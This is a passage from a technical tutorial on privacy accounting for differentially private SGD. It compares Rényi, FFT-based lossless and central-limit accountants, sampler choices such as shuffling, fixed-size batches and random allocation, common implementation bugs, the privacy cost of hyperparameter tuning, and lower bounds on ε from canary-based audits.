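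Different pairs of datasets may be the worst at different thresholds, so a single worst pair need not exist. Zhu and colleagues prove that a tight dominating pair of distributions still exists. As a function of x, the divergence of any pair of distributions is convex and decreasing, starts at 1, and never falls below 1 − x. Conversely, every function with these properties is the divergence of some pair of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The upper envelope of such functions has the same properties, so it is also the divergence of some pair.

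They also prove that dominating pairs compose. If each step has a dominating pair that holds whatever the earlier outputs were, then drawing independently from those pairs gives a dominating pair for the whole run. In the example run, the pair for removing Ann's record at each step is (1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²) and N(0, σ²). Adding her record reverses the pair. The accountant composes each direction separately and keeps the larger δ.

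The Rényi accountant for the example run uses the same pair of distributions as the lossless one, so the lossless ε cannot be larger than the Rényi ε. The rule that converts Rényi divergences to ε must be valid for every pair with those divergences, including this one, so it cannot give an ε below this pair's exact value.

### Adding losses with a Fourier transform

The total privacy loss of the dominating pair is a sum of 1,000 independent random losses. The density of a sum of two independent variables is the convolution of their densities, and a fast Fourier transform (FFT) turns convolution into multiplication. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela, 2019) applies this to DP-SGD.

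1. Choose a range of losses from −L to L and divide it into n equal intervals.
2. Compute the density of one step's loss at each grid point. For the sampled Gaussian, a loss of s corresponds to the output z = σ² ln((e^s − 1 + q)/q) + 1/2.
3. Take the FFT, raise each of its values to the power T, and transform back.
4. Add up (1 − e^(ε−s)) times the probability at s, over all grid points s above ε. The result is δ(ε).
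5. To find ε for a given δ, repeat step 4 with Newton's method, which needs no new transforms.

If the steps have different settings, the accountant multiplies the transforms of their loss densities in step 3 instead of raising a single transform to the T-th power.

Errors from the grid and the cut-off can make privacy look better than it is. In one test with q = 0.01, σ = 1.5, T = 10,000 and ε = 1, Koskela and colleagues obtained δ ≈ 0.0496. Cutting the range off at L = 2 gave only 0.0422, because it removed part of the upper tail. With L = 4, the result was already accurate to about five decimal places. Koskela and colleagues bounded the error from the cut-off but only estimated the error from the grid, by comparing results for n and 2n points. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) gives a full error analysis, which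 also covers runs whose steps differ.

Gopi and colleagues made the calculation much cheaper. Rounding a loss to the nearest grid point moves it by a small amount, and over T steps these errors could all point the same way. Their algorithm shifts the grid slightly so that the rounded loss has the same average as the truncated original. The rounding errors then have mean zero and mostly cancel, so the total error grows with √T instead of T. To keep the error in ε below a tolerance e_ε and the error in δ below e_δ, a grid spacing of

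h = e_ε / √( (T/2) · ln(12/e_δ) )

is enough. For the example run, with tolerances of 0.1 in ε and 10⁻⁸ in δ, the spacing is about 0.001. Their rule for the range gives L ≈ 5.4, so the grid has about 11,000 points, which is a trivial amount of work for a computer.

The output is a lower and an upper bound on the true δ(ε) curve, and the safe choice is to report the upper one. With a tolerance of 0.1, the example run's ε of 1.83 would be reported as 1.93. A tolerance of 0.01 gives 1.84 but needs ten times as many points.

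### The example run and published comparisons

Zhu and colleagues avoid the grid of losses by extending the moments behind the Rényi curve from real orders to complex ones. At complex orders, the moments are a Fourier transform of the loss distribution, so numerical integration recovers δ(ε) from them. For the example run's dominating pair, this kind of calculation gives ε ≈ 1.83 for removing a record and a smaller value for adding one.

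The Rényi result of 2.11 is therefore valid but conservative. At ε = 2.11, the guarantee holds with a δ of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, a ninth of the 10⁻⁵ used in the Rényi calculation. Alternatively, training could continue for about 1,340 steps before the lossless ε reached 2.11.

Published comparisons for Poisson-sampled DP-SGD agree with this. At q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Koskela and colleagues found a small gap between their method and Zhu and Wang's Rényi accountant for Poisson sampling on long runs, and a much larger gap on short ones. On short runs, the jump in the Rényi curve keeps the conversion penalty large however little information the run leaks. At q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, Gopi and colleagues found that the Rényi accountant significantly overestimated ε for runs of up to 2,000 steps.

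### Trade-off functions and the central-limit shortcut

The lossless guarantee can also be stated in terms of the error rates of attacks. A *trade-off function* f gives, for each false positive rate x, the smallest fraction of members that any attack can miss. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses this function to define privacy. A mechanism is f-differentially private if no attack on neighbouring datasets has a miss rate below f(x) at any false positive rate x. On a plot of miss rate against false positive rate, each pair (ε, δ(ε)) rules out attacks below two straight lines. Together these lines trace out f, so f contains the same information as δ(ε).

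One family of trade-off functions has a special role. Suppose an attacker must decide whether a number came from N(0, 1) or N(μ, 1). The best true positive rate at a false positive rate of x is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(x) + μ ).

A mechanism that is at least this hard to attack satisfies *μ-Gaussian differential privacy*. One release with Gaussian noise has μ = 1/σ, and T such releases together have μ = √T/σ. For other mechanisms, Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem, which shows that the trade-off function of the whole run approaches a Gaussian one when many steps each leak very little.

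This suggests a shortcut for DP-SGD that needs neither a Rényi curve nor an FFT. The variance of one step's loss is roughly q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1), so over the run

μ ≈ q · √( T(e^(1/σ²) − 1) ) ≈ 0.41.

By this estimate, the run leaks as much as a single Gaussian release with a standard deviation of 2.4. Putting σ = 1/μ into the exact Gaussian formula gives ε ≈ 1.62 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

That value is too low because the approximation fits the middle of the loss distribution well, but a δ of 10⁻⁵ depends on the far tail, which is heavier than a Gaussian's. About one run in 1,700 that includes Ann's record has a step with an output above 5, and that single step adds at least 0.64 to the total loss, more than 1.5 times the total's standard deviation. At ε = 1.62, the true δ is about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, nearly five times the stated value. Gopi and colleagues also found that the central-limit value was significantly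 below the true ε in their comparison.

The theorem also has a version with an explicit error bound for finite T, but the bound is too large to justify the shortcut. It shrinks like 1/√T, which is about 0.03 for a thousand steps. Even with a small constant in front, that is far larger than a δ of 10⁻⁵. Anyone who reports a Gaussian parameter μ should therefore derive it from a valid bound on the trade-off function, not from the limit.

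| Method | ε for the example run at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Valid upper bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up (ε, δ) pairs | 840 | Yes |
| Rényi, Mironov's rule | 2.54 | Yes |
| Rényi, tangent rule | 2.11 | Yes |
| Lossless | 1.83 | Yes, with the numerical error added |
| Central-limit approximation | 1.62 | No |

Asoodeh and colleagues compared Rényi accounting with the central limit method at σ = 0.6, q = 0.003 and 10,000 steps, and reported a smaller ε from their improved Rényi conversion. The comparison is weak evidence for either method, because they appear to have used a leading-term formula for the Rényi curve, about q²α/σ², which Abadi and colleagues derived for σ of at least 1. At σ = 0.6 the actual curve is about 2.7 times as high, even at low orders.

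### Where Rényi accounting is easier to use

Lossless accounting is tighter for standard DP-SGD, but people still use Rényi accountants, partly because they are simple. A Rényi total takes one multiplication per order, however many steps there are, and an engineer can check it by hand. Rényi accounting also works for extremely small δ, because δ enters the formula only as ln(1/δ). Gopi and colleagues' lossless accounting software accepts only δ above 10⁻¹⁰, since rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic swamp smaller values. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is barely above that limit, and the 10⁻²⁴ in Ponomareva and colleagues' example of group privacy is far below it. However, some mechanisms have useful (ε, δ) guarantees but infinite Rényi divergences, and only a lossless accountant works for them.

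Rényi bounds also make it easy to change plans during training. With a *Rényi filter*, due to Feldman and Zrnic, an engineer can choose later noise levels after looking at the half-trained model. The plain rule for adding up steps does not cover such choices. The engineer fixes an order α and a total budget r. The filter keeps a running total of the steps' ρ(α) values and stops training before any step that would push the total above r.

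The proof differs slightly from the earlier one. With two steps, the second step's bound may depend on the first output x, but the filter keeps it at or below r − ρ₁(α) for every x. The inner integral is then at most e^((α−1)(r−ρ₁(α))), which does not depend on x, so the joint divergence is at most r. Working backwards from the last step extends the argument to any number of steps.

Filters allow a separate account for each record. The standard analysis assumes that every gradient has the full length C, but many are shorter. If Ann's gradient is only C/2 long, the noise is twice as large relative to her contribution, and her divergence at order 2 in the example run falls to about a sixth. A filter can keep her record in training until its own total reaches r, and then leave it out. These totals depend on the data, so publishing them would leak information.

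Lossless guarantees are harder to use in this way because each one is a whole curve. Two trade-off functions can cross, in which case neither is stronger. It is also unclear how much of a budget remains after subtracting one function from another. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) identifies cases where a filter works. In one, each step's trade-off function matches some number of repetitions of the same basic mechanism, so the filter only has to count them.

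### Fixed-size batches

Poisson sampling gives batches of varying size, which makes GPU memory use harder to plan. Many engineers prefer a batch of exactly b records, drawn at random without repeats, so that q = b/n. This changes the privacy analysis because a record that enters a full batch replaces another, so the sum of clipped gradients can change by 2C instead of C.

Birrell, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent with Fixed-Size Minibatches*, bound the Rényi curve of such a step. For add-or-remove neighbours, their bound equals the Poisson curve with σ halved. At the example run's settings, this raises the divergence at order 2 from 1.72 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.3 × 10⁻³, a factor of about 31.

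Bok found that a Rényi accountant can give a smaller ε than a lossless one for replace-one neighbours. This is possible because the two accountants use different dominating pairs. When both use the same pair, lossless accounting is never worse.

To see why, consider one place in the batch. With probability 1 − q it holds some other record, with clipped gradient g₀, in both runs. With probability q it holds Ann's record in one run, with gradient g₁, and her replacement in the other, with gradient g₂. After subtracting the rest of the batch, the outputs to compare are

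(1 − q) · N(g₀, σ²C²I) + q · N(g₁, σ²C²I) and (1 − q) · N(g₀, σ²C²I) + q · N(g₂, σ²C²I).

Any two of the three gradients are at most 2C apart.

At thresholds above 1, the hockey-stick divergence is largest when g₂ equals g₀ and g₁ is 2C away, so that it compares a mixture with a plain Gaussian. At thresholds below 1, it is largest in the reverse case, with g₁ equal to g₀. A dominating pair has to cover all thresholds, so the lossless accountant must combine the two cases into one pair that is worse than either. The excess is harmless for a single step, because only thresholds of 1 or more affect its ε, but it accumulates over many steps.

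A Rényi bound at order α only has to hold at that order, so one choice of gradients is enough. Bok proves that a worst choice always puts g₁ at distance 2C from both g₀ and g₂. The three points form an isosceles triangle, so the accountant only has to search over the distance between g₀ and g₂. At high orders, the worst distance is zero. At a given order, it is 2C if q is small enough, which makes the triangle equilateral.

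The table gives some of Bok's values of ε for δ = 10⁻⁶. The last two columns use the earlier Rényi bounds by Birrell and colleagues and by Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan.

| q | σ | Steps | Bok (Rényi) | Lossless | Birrell and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.12 | 0.58 | 1.66 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 250 | 1.77 | 1.34 | 3.27 | 2.21 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1,000 | 2.44 | 2.51 | 4.93 | 4.02 |
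| 0.01 | 2 | 8,000 | 7.00 | 7.84 | 10.89 | 12.63 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 1,000 | 10.59 | 11.48 | 29.34 | 20.08 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 8,000 | 2.37 | 2.55 | 2.62 | 5.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | 17.79 | 16.96 | 100 or more | 23.29 |

At σ = 2, Bok's accountant starts to do better than the lossless one as the number of steps or the sampling rate grows, mostly by less than 13%. The lossless accountant does better in short runs, sometimes by a factor of two or three, and in every listed setting with σ = 1. At σ = 8, the two are usually within a few percent of each other for longer runs.

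Bok explains the trend with a limit in which T grows and q shrinks while Tq² stays fixed. In this limit, the lossless result approaches Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ, and the Rényi curve approaches the line λα/2. A Gaussian release with parameter μ would have the line μ²α/2, and μ² is always greater than λ (37% greater at σ = 2). For large ε, this difference outweighs the loss from the Rényi conversion, and the ratio between the two values of δ grows without bound.

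The three Rényi bounds differ mainly in how they handle small q. For one step, their leading terms are

- Wang and colleagues: 2α(e^(4/σ²) − 1)q²
- Birrell and colleagues, and Bok: α(e^(4/σ²) − e^(2/σ²))q².

For large σ, the second is a quarter of the first. Birrell and colleagues obtain it from a Taylor expansion in q and bound the remainder, which can be large. At σ = 2, q = 0.01 and α = 8, the leading term is 8.6 × 10⁻⁴, and their q³ term adds 9.6 × 10⁻⁴. The q³ term in Bok's expansion is negative and lowers the total by about 5%. This is why, in the table, Birrell and colleagues' bound is close to Bok's at σ = 4 but useless at σ = 1.

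Bok's bound probably still has some slack, because all three clipped gradients lie in a ball of radius C, which is too small to contain an equilateral triangle with sides of 2C. Lossless accountants may improve too. Bok leaves open whether they could use a pair that covers only some thresholds, though the most obvious way to do this is known to be invalid.

Until then, an engineer who trains with fixed-size batches can compute both values and report the smaller, since both are valid guarantees for the same run and the same neighbours. The example run uses Poisson sampling and add-or-remove neighbours. In that setting both accountants start from the same tight pair, so the lossless value of 1.83 is better.

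## Checking that the code does what the analysis assumes

The example run's ε of 1.83 holds only if the training script does what the proof assumes. The script must draw each batch by Poisson sampling, clip every record's gradient separately, add fresh noise of the right size and divide by a fixed number. Mistakes in these steps rarely cause an error message, and some improve accuracy by leaving the noise too small. An engineer has to look for them deliberately, and it is easiest to check the steps in the order the script runs them.

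### Shuffled batches

Deep learning libraries usually shuffle the records at the start of each epoch (one pass through the data) and cut them into batches of equal size. Fixed batch sizes suit GPUs and compilers, and Poisson sampling needs random access to the whole dataset, which is slow when the data does not fit in memory. Many teams therefore shuffle but compute ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. Abadi and colleagues described doing this in 2016. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), many large-scale implementations still favour shuffling.

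A record has the same 1% chance of being in any given batch under Poisson sampling and shuffling, but the two can give very different values of ε. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) identifies settings where ε is several times larger with shuffling. For one epoch of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Poisson sampling gives an ε below 1.96 and shuffling gives one above 10.99. Going through the records in a fixed, known order would give about 11.0, so shuffling adds almost no protection here.

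The extra leakage comes from the other records. Suppose gradients have one coordinate, C = 1, Ann's clipped gradient is +1 and everyone else's is −1. Each batch has b records, so the noisy sum is centred on −b + 2 for the batch that includes Ann and on −b for every other batch. If a blank record takes her place, the sum for that batch is centred on −b + 1. One batch stands out in both cases, which helps the attacker find the batch that contains either Ann's record or the blank one. Under Poisson sampling, the other records' batches do not depend on Ann's, so the attacker learns nothing from them about which batches include her.

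We can compute the same bound for the example run, which has ten epochs of 100 steps. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε for one epoch is 0.73 with Poisson sampling, at least 4.06 with shuffling, and 4.38 in a fixed order. Over ten epochs, ε also depends on whether the script reshuffles. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the bound to several epochs, and for a script that shuffles once and keeps the order it gives ε = 17.86, which equals the fixed-order value to two decimals. If the script reshuffles before each epoch, ε is between 4.06 and 17.86, and nobody has a tight upper bound for that case.

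Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, looked for the gap in published work by audit, which turns an attack's success rate into a lower bound on ε. They took 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image classifiers and language models. In two-thirds of them, shuffling leaked substantially more than the Poisson ε allows. These are four of the settings with large gaps for their dataset:

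| Dataset | σ | Steps per epoch | Epochs | ε for Poisson sampling | Audited lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| QNLI (questions) | 0.87 | 195 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Places-365 (photographs) | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

These audits tested a simplified mechanism that adds noise to batch sums, not trained networks, and let the attacker choose every gradient. The team also trained a small network on pictures of clothing with a nominal ε of 1. When the attacker could choose one gradient in each batch, the lower bound on ε was 3.46 for batches of 100 and 0.96 for batches of 1,000. When the attacker controlled only the target's own gradient, the lower bound never exceeded the nominal ε. A model trained with shuffling may therefore be hard to attack in practice, but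 the ε computed by assuming Poisson sampling is still wrong, because differential privacy is supposed to hold even if the attacker controls all the other records.

Some data loaders shuffle less than their users think. Loaders for large datasets often shuffle only within a buffer, and some scripts form the batches first and shuffle only their order. With a nominal ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of at least 0.29 for a buffer of 1,000 out of 10,000 records, and at least 1.00 for batching before shuffling. A search of public code on GitHub found about 290 files that batch before shuffling and 10,800 that use the correct order. That code was for ordinary training, but people often build private training on such pipelines.

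### Samplers that have their own analysis

The most direct fix is to make Poisson batches fit fixed-size hardware. Chua and colleagues set a maximum batch size B, randomly drop records from any batch that exceeds it, and fill smaller batches with dummy records of weight zero. Dropping records changes the mechanism slightly, which adds at most

T · (1 + e^ε) · Pr[batch larger than B]

to δ. For the example run, B = 600 would add about 0.04, which ruins the guarantee, while B = 700 adds less than 10⁻¹³. The memory for 200 spare places per batch is the price. On a set of 46 million advertising records, models trained this way were about as accurate as shuffled ones with the same noise. At small values of ε they were more accurate than shuffled models with the extra noise that shuffling is known to need.

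*Balls-and-bins sampling* keeps more of the convenience of shuffling. In each epoch, every record goes into one batch, chosen at random and independently of all other records. Each record is used exactly once per epoch, as with shuffling, but the other records no longer give away Ann's position. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, prove that an epoch of T steps has the tight dominating pair

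- with the record: an equal mixture of N(eₜ, σ²I) over the steps t = 1, …, T
- without the record: N(0, σ²I),

where eₜ is the vector with a 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere. The scheme is never less private than shuffling, and in practical settings it is about as private as Poisson sampling or better. At order 2, for example, one epoch of the example run has a Rényi divergence of 0.0170 with balls-and-bins and 0.0172 with Poisson sampling.

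The ordinary accountants do not apply, because a record in one batch cannot be in another batch of the same epoch, so the steps are not separate mechanisms whose privacy losses add up. Chua and colleagues estimate δ by simulation, drawing many outputs from the dominating pair and averaging. They sample the rare outputs that determine a small δ more often.

In a closely related scheme, each record takes part in exactly k of the run's T steps, chosen at random. Feldman and Shenfeld analysed it in 2025 as *random allocation*, and other researchers call it balanced iteration subsampling. For the example run, k would be 10. Balls-and-bins with fresh batches in each epoch also uses every record ten times, but once per epoch, whereas random allocation can use a record several times in one epoch and not at all in another. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation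 DP-SGD* (2026) points out that the two need separate calculations, although some papers call both random allocation.

Dong and Özgür (2026) argue in *Less Random, More Private* that using each record exactly k times gives the best privacy when σ is very small or very large, among all schemes that assign each record to batches independently of the other records. Under Poisson sampling, the number of uses varies. About one record in 300 enters 20 or more batches of the example run, where the average is 10, and those records are more exposed. These rare cases matter when δ is small, and fixing the count removes them. The advantage is negligible when the noise is large.

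One of their comparisons has the example run's T, δ and average number of uses, with a target of ε = 1.26. Poisson sampling needs σ = 1.22 and the balanced scheme needs 1.18. The largest saving in their tests was 9.6%. Rényi accounting does very badly here, since the existing Rényi bound for the balanced scheme asks for σ = 2.09 to reach the same target. The better figure comes from simulation, which requires the likelihood ratio of each simulated output, averaged over all the ways to choose 10 steps out of 1,000. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ of them. Dong and Özgür avoid listing them with a recursion. If wₜ is the likelihood ratio at step t alone, and F(t, r) is the sum over all ways to place r remaining uses in steps t to T, then

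F(t, r) = F(t + 1, r) + wₜ · F(t + 1, r − 1),

because step t is either skipped or used. This takes about 10,000 operations. A simulated δ is only an estimate, so a certified guarantee also has to include the chance that the simulation was misleading.

*Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) describes random allocation as the leading candidate to replace Poisson sampling, and tight accounting for shuffling as an open problem. According to *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026), the most accurate analysis gives random allocation slightly better privacy than Poisson sampling in nearly all settings with the same noise and expected batch size. Batch sizes still vary under random allocation, so it also needs a maximum batch size. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) provides accounting for random allocation with this cap, including when an observer can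 see how many records each batch holds.

### Clipping, and layers that mix records

The next step in the script computes and clips the gradients. Standard training code averages the gradients over the batch before the script can access them individually, so it is easiest to clip that average. Suppose the script clips the average to length C and then adds noise with standard deviation σC/500, the right amount for an average of 500 separately clipped gradients. One record can still reverse the clipped average, which changes it by 2C. With σ = 1, that change is 1,000 times the standard deviation of the noise.

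TensorFlow Privacy has an option called microbatches, which averages the gradients of a few records and clips each average. One record can reverse the direction of its group's average, so the sensitivity is 2C, and an accountant that assumes C will compute an ε that is too small.

Batch normalization, a common network layer, causes a subtler failure. It rescales each record's values using the mean and variance of the whole batch, so removing Ann's record also changes everybody else's gradient. Each of about 500 clipped gradients can move by up to 2C, so the sum can move by about 1,000C even though no gradient's norm exceeds C. The layer also stores running averages of the data inside the model, without noise. Opacus therefore rejects models with batch normalization. Group normalization and layer normalization avoid both problems because they use only values from the same record. Loss functions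 that compare the records in a batch with one another, as in contrastive learning, can also make one record's gradient depend on the others, and checking the model's layers won't detect this.

One test finds most of these errors. With the noise turned off and the weights and batch fixed, it computes the clipped sum with and without one record. The two sums should differ by a vector of length at most C. The test should then be repeated with that record's loss multiplied by a million, because ordinary records may have gradients too short to expose a missing clip.

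### The size and quality of the noise

The noise must match the sensitivity of the sum, which depends on both the sampler and the neighbour definition. If a script takes σ = 1 from a calculation that assumes Poisson sampling and add-or-remove neighbours, but draws fixed-size batches, its effective σ is 0.5 by the bound of Birrell and colleagues. Sampling with replacement, which PyTorch users often choose to balance rare classes, can put the same record into a batch twice.

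Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues documented such an error in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). They audited the public code for a new private training method with a stated guarantee of ε = 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models with a chosen image in the data and 100,000 without it. Their attack reported the image as present for about 4.9% of the first group and 0.17% of the second. If ε had been 0.21, the rate for the first group could have been at most about 0.22%. The true ε was therefore at least 2.79, with a chance of error below one in a billion. The code handled the batch size wrongly when it set the sensitivity, so it added too little noise. Because the bug was in the code and not in the method's proof, reading the paper more carefully would not have revealed it.

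After adding noise, the script divides by the batch size. The divisor should be the expected size, 500 in the example run, but general-purpose code tends to use the actual size. In a network with a million weights, the length of the noise vector varies by only about 0.07% from step to step, while dividing by 501 instead of 500 shrinks it by 0.2%. An attacker who knows the other records in the batch can therefore often tell whether Ann's was included, even if her gradient is zero. An attacker without that knowledge would learn much less, because the batch size already varies by about 22. But the proof allows for an attacker who knows the other records, so the computed ε doesn't apply when the code divides by the actual size.

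Even noise of the right size can fail to protect privacy, because computers store only finitely many numbers and a program's Gaussian generator can produce only some of them. If the true answer is 0, adding noise and rounding gives one set of possible results, and if it is 1, the set is slightly different. A result that belongs to only one of the sets reveals the true answer, however large σ is. Mironov demonstrated this attack on Laplace noise in 2012, and Jin, McMurtry and colleagues extended it to Gaussian noise, including DP-SGD, in *Are We There Yet?* (2022). The attack needs the exact digits of a noisy sum, which are not directly visible in a finished model, so it matters most where other parties see each update. Opacus has a secure mode that makes the attack much harder by combining several Gaussian draws from a cryptographic random number generator. Another remedy rounds the gradients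 to a grid and adds discrete Gaussian noise, for which Canonne and colleagues designed an exact sampling method.

Many scripts save the random seed so that others can reproduce a run, but anyone who has the seed can regenerate the noise that protects the training data and subtract it.

### Errors in the accounting

The script's settings then go into an accountant, where two errors are easy to make even if the software is correct. Lebeda, Regehr, Kamath and Steinke describe both in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*.

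One error is to find the worst pair of neighbouring datasets for a single step and assume that it stays the worst after many. A small example shows why it may not. A mechanism publishes a bit that is 1 with probability 75% if Ann's record is in the sample and 25% if it is not, and each record enters the sample half of the time. The bit is then 1 with probability 50% if her record is in the dataset and 25% otherwise. Take ε = ln(4/3), or about 0.29, and compute the smallest valid δ in both directions:

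| Number of uses | δ for removing the record | δ for adding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.229 |

After one use of the mechanism, removing a record requires a larger δ than adding one at every ε where either direction requires a δ above zero. An accountant that composed only the removal direction for this reason would report δ = 0.167 after two uses, but the true value is 0.229. Rényi accounting for DP-SGD does not have this problem, but other accountants should compose both directions before comparing them.

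The other error is to treat fixed-size batches as if they were Poisson batches. Lebeda and colleagues give realistic DP-SGD settings in which ε ≈ 1 for Poisson sampling but ε > 10 for fixed-size batches drawn without replacement. The error often involves a change in the definition of neighbours too, because Poisson results usually assume add-or-remove and fixed-size results usually assume replace-one. For the example run's q, σ and T at δ = 10⁻⁶, Rényi accounting gives ε = 2.44 for Poisson sampling with add-or-remove neighbours, while Bok's table gives a lossless ε of 16.96 for fixed-size batches with replace-one neighbours. An engineer who sees "batch size 500" in a configuration file and enters q = 0.01 into a Poisson accountant will get 2.44, however the loader draws its batches.

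### Hyperparameter tuning

The accountant covers only one training run. Engineers usually try many settings and keep the model that scores best, and that choice also adds privacy loss. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021), Papernot and Steinke give an example in which the chosen setting alone reveals whether an outlier was in the data.

Adding up the Rényi curves of all the runs is always valid. For 30 runs with the example run's settings, it gives ε = 12.7, which also covers publishing all 30 models. Releasing only the best model and keeping the others secret does not help much when the number of runs is fixed. Suppose each run is ε-differentially private and can turn out good or bad. The best of k runs is bad only if all k are bad, so its probability of being bad is the k-th power of a single run's. Ann's record can change the single-run probability by a factor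 of up to e^ε, and therefore the k-th power by up to e^(kε), the same as if all the runs had been published.

Papernot and Steinke, building on work by Liu and Talwar, make the number of runs random. In one version, the script picks a setting at random from a list fixed in advance, trains a model, and stops with probability 1/m; otherwise it repeats these steps. The number of runs therefore has a geometric distribution with mean m, and the script releases only the best model. If each run satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, the whole search has a privacy loss of at most 3ε, however large m is. A different distribution for the number of runs lowers this bound to 2ε.

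For Rényi accounting, let r(α) be the total for one complete training run. The search then has the Rényi bound

r′(α) = r(α) + ln(m)/(α − 1) + 2 · [ (1 − 1/α₂) · r(α₂) + ln(m)/α₂ ],

where α₂ is a second order that the accountant can choose freely. To prove it, let x be the chance that a single run scores no higher than some model y. The probability of releasing y is the probability that one run produces y, multiplied by

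(1/m) / (1 − (1 − 1/m) · x)².

This factor is at most m, which gives the term with ln(m)/(α − 1). It also depends on Ann's record through x. But the expression inside the square is the probability of an event and is at least 1/m, so Mironov's limit on how much one record can change a probability applies to it. The factor of 2 in the last term comes from the square.

For the example run with m = 30, the best choices are α = 8 and α₂ = 6. The second term is 0.49 and the last is 2.11, so ε rises from 2.11 to 4.70. With m = 300, ε rises only to 5.78, because the bound depends on the logarithm of m. The number of runs is hard to plan, because a search with m = 30 has about a 5% chance of needing more than 90 runs and a 3% chance of stopping after the first.

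The formula has conditions that a tuning script can easily break. Every setting on the list must satisfy the same curve r(α), so a search over σ or T has to use the curve for the least private combination. If the score comes from private validation records, computing it must be part of the private run. An engineer who looks at the results so far before deciding whether to continue is no longer following the procedure the formula assumes.

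Later work has lowered the ε that tuning adds. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (Koskela, Redberg and Wang, 2024) replaces the Rényi curve with the full relation between ε and δ and obtains a smaller ε for the same search. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023) run the search on a random subset of the records, which reduces both ε and computing time, and then adjust the chosen settings for the full dataset. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the general bound is tight for some mechanisms but that audits of tuned DP-SGD detect much less privacy loss than it allows, and they proved better bounds for that case. Tuning on public data that resembles the private data adds nothing to ε.

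### Checklist

The expected values are for the example run.

1. **Batch sizes.** Record the sizes of all 1,000 batches on dummy data. They should vary around 500 with a standard deviation of about 22. Constant sizes mean that the loader shuffles, draws fixed-size batches or pads them, in which case count only the real records.
2. **Uses per record.** Count how many batches each record enters. Poisson sampling gives about 10 with a standard deviation of about 3. If every record has exactly 10, use the accountant for the sampler that produced them.
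3. **Clipping.** With the noise off, removing a record should change the clipped sum by at most C, even after multiplying its loss by a million.
4. **Separate records.** Replace one record in a batch and confirm that the other records' gradients stay exactly the same.
5. **Noise.** Run a step on an empty batch. Each coordinate should have standard deviation C before division and C/500 after it, with new values at every step.
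6. **Random numbers.** Use a cryptographic generator for the noise and the batches, and do not keep the seed.
7. **Accountant.** Enter the example run. A Rényi accountant should return 2.11, or 2.54 with the older conversion rule, and a lossless one about 1.83. Then check that the real run's sampler, neighbour definition and number of steps match what was entered, including steps repeated after a crash.
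8. **Other uses of the data.** List every decision that depended on private records, such as the learning rate, the stopping time and the choice of final model. Either add its cost or make the decision again with public data.

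## Testing the guarantee by attack

An accountant gives an upper limit on the ε of a training procedure, while a *privacy audit* gives a lower limit by attacking the procedure and measuring how often the attack succeeds. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) treats an audited ε above the stated one as evidence that the guarantee is false. Audits of this kind exposed the shuffling and noise errors described above. Most audited values are below the stated ε, and those are harder to interpret.

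### From error rates to a lower bound

The general procedure, which *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out as pseudocode, has six steps.

1. Choose a dataset and a *canary*, a record that should be easy to detect, such as a blank image or one with a wrong label.
2. Before each training run, toss a coin to decide whether to include the canary.
3. Score each trained model, for example by its error on the canary, and guess "present" if the score passes a threshold.
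4. Count the false positives and the misses.
5. Replace both observed error rates with upper confidence limits.
6. Find the smallest ε that allows error rates this low.

Step 6 uses the two limits on membership inference from the testing reading of (ε, δ). If f is the upper confidence limit on the false positive rate and m is the one on the miss rate, then

ε ≥ max{ ln((1 − m − δ)/f), ln((1 − f − δ)/m) }.

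Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack makes no errors. The true error rates could still be slightly above zero. An error rate of 0.30% would produce 1,000 correct guesses 5% of the time, so the 95% upper confidence limit is 0.30% for each rate. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives ε ≥ 5.8. This is the highest lower bound the audit can give, even for a procedure that publishes every record in full.

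For both limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each must hold with 97.5% confidence. That raises the limits to 0.37% and lowers ε to 5.60, the ceiling that *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives for 1,000 trials. With N runs on each side, the ceiling is roughly ln(N/3). An auditor therefore needs about 9,000 error-free runs on each side to certify ε = 8, and about 66,000 to certify ε = 10.

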